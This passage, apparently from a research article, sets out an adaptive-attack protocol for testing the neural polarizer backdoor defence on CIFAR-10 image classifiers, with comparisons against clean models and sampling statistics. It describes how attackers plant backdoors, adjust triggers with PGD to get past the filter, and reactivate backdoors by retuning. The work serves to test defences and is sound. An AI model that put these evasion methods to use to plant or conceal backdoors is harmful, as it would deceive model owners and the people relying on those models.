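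The tester can then search for a small additional change, δ, that makes the trigger work again on many images. Zhu, Liang and Wu give their attacker 1,000 triggered images for this search, and the white-box version of their attack was stronger with more images. The same δ should work on images not used in the search, because an attacker may have to prepare δ in advance.

Retuning on a few poisoned images shows how much of the backdoor is left. The polarizer leaves the original weights unchanged, so quick relearning of the backdoor would not contradict its designers' claims, but it would matter to an owner who plans to keep training the model. The tester should retune once by training only the polarizer and once by training the whole network, because an owner might do either.

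### Comparing with clean models

The tester should also run every attack on clean models. In the re-activation tests on CIFAR-10, most of the white-box attack's success did not depend on a backdoor.

The clean networks should also have a polarizer, trained in the same way. Training against perturbations may make any network harder to fool, and if only the backdoored network had a polarizer, this effect could hide the backdoor's contribution. The tester should also search for a new δ on each clean network, because a δ computed for one network may fail on another for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

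Testers can also add δ to images without the trigger. If δ works just as well without the trigger, the original trigger does not contribute to the attack. The attacker may still have made the network unusually easy to push towards the target label, which the comparison with clean networks would reveal.

Testing the filter on clean models also measures how much accuracy it removes when there is no backdoor. This matters because a buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor will have to filter the clean ones too. Abad and colleagues applied several defences to unpoisoned CIFAR-100 networks. Average accuracy was 68.3% after NAD and only 39.6% after i-BAU.

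### Attack effort and the worst case

An attack that stops too early makes a defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate doesn't rise. They found ten random starting points effective, and they recommend at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. If that attack does better than PGD, something is wrong with the gradients or with the way the tester uses them.

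The tester should also plot ASR against the size of the allowed change. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that their attack's ASR approached 100% against every defence once the bound on that change was large enough. At such bounds, ASR doesn't distinguish purified models from clean ones, so the tester should compare them at a bound where the attack rarely succeeds on clean models.

An average can understate the success of an attacker who can choose among triggers. Suppose two triggers each get past a filter on a different 6% of images. The average ASR is 6%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 12%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a defense as having failed on an image if any of the attacks succeeds on it. For backdoors, the tester should report the share of images on which any trigger succeeds, along with the average ASR and the ASR for the worst combination of trigger,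 label and network.

Results also depend on chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times with a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-100 network. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. Wu and colleagues also report large fluctuations when they repeat an attack, which they attribute to the random choice of images to poison.

The blended trigger's attack success rate against the polarizer varied a lot between poisoning rates. With only one figure per setting in the table, readers can't tell whether the differences come from the poisoning rates or from chance.

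### A protocol for the neural polarizer

The protocol below applies these requirements to CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18, the setting where the polarizer has the most published results. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but the tester should fix them before running any attack.

Of the 50,000 training images, the defender gets 2,500 and keeps that choice secret, along with the random seed. The attacker gets the other 47,500 and knows everything else about the method. Four attackers face the filter:

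| Attacker | Planting the backdoor | Using the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Runs the standard BackdoorBench attacks | Submits the original trigger |
| Prepared | Trains the network against private polarizers | Submits the original trigger |
| Prepared, without the filter's weights | Same | Adjusts the trigger on private polarizers |
| Prepared, with the filter's weights | Same | Adjusts the trigger on the defender's polarizer |

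The prepared attackers try four triggers: a single bright pixel, an 8×8 chequered patch, a faint picture blended over the whole image, and a slight warp. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel always stays within the filter's bound of 3, while the patch can change an image by up to √192 ≈ 13.9. The attackers combine each trigger with three choices of target label (the most common runner-up class, the rarest one, and every class), for twelve combinations in total.

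The test then runs as follows:

1. Train two networks for each of the twelve combinations, using four private polarizers that the attacker replaces every five epochs over 100 epochs. Purify each network and measure ASR.
2. Pick the three most successful combinations and train ten new networks for each. New networks are necessary because the best of twelve results is probably partly luck.
3. Train ten clean networks with the same settings and random seeds, and give each of them a polarizer.
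4. Run the search for δ on the clean networks and find the largest bound at which it succeeds on no more than 10% of images. Use this bound for every adjusted trigger.
5. Adjust the triggers with PGD from ten starting points, beginning with 100 steps and doubling until ASR rises by less than one point. Repeat the search with a method that uses only the model's output scores.
6. Retune the purified networks and the clean ones on 1,000 images for five epochs, as Min and colleagues did, with the same few poisoned images in each set.
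7. Repeat the most successful attack on Tiny ImageNet and on a different type of network.

The tester measures ASR on test images from outside the target class. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 such images when there is one target. They also measure clean accuracy (ACC), how often the network assigns triggered images to their true class, and how long the defence takes. For each quantity, they report the average, the spread and the worst result across the ten networks.

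Suppose the owner can accept an ASR of 5% and a loss of three points of accuracy. The filter fails if any of these things happens:

- The original trigger has an ASR above 5% in any purified network, whether or not the attacker prepared.
- For any of the three combinations, the adjusted trigger succeeds on average at least ten points more often in the backdoored networks than in the matching clean ones.
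- The filter lowers average accuracy by more than three points, in backdoored or clean networks.

If the prepared attacker can't get a BadNets patch past the weak layer trained on clean images alone, the result is inconclusive. The retuning results don't count towards failure, but if the owner plans to keep training the model, fast relearning is a reason not to rely on the filter.

The 2023 polarizer would fail even against an attacker who hadn't prepared for it, because its published ASR against the ordinary Trojan backdoor is 6.51%, above the 5% limit. The attention-based version that Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025 is a better candidate. Its ASR averaged 0.46% over seven standard attacks, so none of the seven can have exceeded 5%. In a test of this version, the attacker would rehearse with the class-conditional filter and also try the decoy trigger.

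### Sampling error

Suppose an attack fails on all of 1,000 test images. If the images are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 0.003, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. For n images, the limit is roughly 3/n, or 0.03% for 9,000 images.

This limit applies only to the combination of attack, network and filter that the tester used. A different trigger has its own success rate, which the 1,000 failures don't measure. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about random testing. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately.

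The number of networks limits the test more than the number of images. If ten independently trained networks all pass, then by the same calculation as many as 26% of such networks could still fail (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 networks, all of which must pass. Testing more images on the same ten networks doesn't help, because every result from a network depends on how its one training run happened to turn out.

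An owner who wants to protect one particular network can get a more precise answer quickly. The network is fixed, so only the filter's training varies. Training 59 polarizers at 55 seconds each takes less than an hour.

The comparison with clean networks has sampling error too. With 9,000 images for each network, success rates of 40% and 30% differ by 10 points, give or take about 1.4. That margin again doesn't include the variation between networks, so the tester should calculate the difference for each of the ten matched pairs and report how much the differences vary.

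### Objections

The rehearsals in the protocol take about 66 hours on one graphics card for all 54 backdoored networks, plus the time for training the networks and adjusting the triggers. Each network requires 80 private polarizers, which together take about 73 minutes to train. One objection is that such tests need too much computing time. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for 2,798 successful experiments, and they warn that evaluation on this scale is hard to sustain, but most of that work went into covering many defences, networks and datasets.

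A designer with less computing power should therefore drop some standard attacks before cutting the rehearsals, since BackdoorBench already provides many results for standard attacks. The objection is stronger for defences that take hours to train or protect large language models. Designers can run the full test on a small model first, although a defence that works there may fail on a larger one.

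Researchers' time may be the greater burden. Carlini and colleagues report that when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Designers can save others most of the rebuilding by releasing their code and trained models.

Another objection is that real attackers know less than the ones in these tests, which is probably true of many. Somebody who slips a few poisoned pictures into a public dataset can't adjust the network's weights to evade a filter. But an attacker who trained the network has those weights and can download the code for the polarizer. Access to the defender's trained layer is a much stronger assumption, so the protocol treats attackers with and without it separately.

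If the filter fails only against an attacker who has the layer's weights, it may still be useful to an owner who runs the model on a private server. Even a filter that fails against every prepared attacker could stop unprepared ones, and it takes only about a minute to train. Abbasi and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of defence, and such a filter could be one of them, but its designers should claim only that it stops unprepared attackers.

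Testing can never be complete. All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed their designers' tests, and a filter that passes the protocol could still fail against a trigger that nobody tried. A proof would be better, but the existing theorem for class-conditional filters is too limited to replace testing.

Incomplete tests can still tell strong defences from weak ones. Attackers have targeted adversarial training since 2017, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, though it scales poorly and doesn't protect against other kinds of change. Its reputation rests on years of attempts to break it by people who didn't design it. Such attempts are rare; in 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence against adversarial examples, only one set out to re-test earlier defences.
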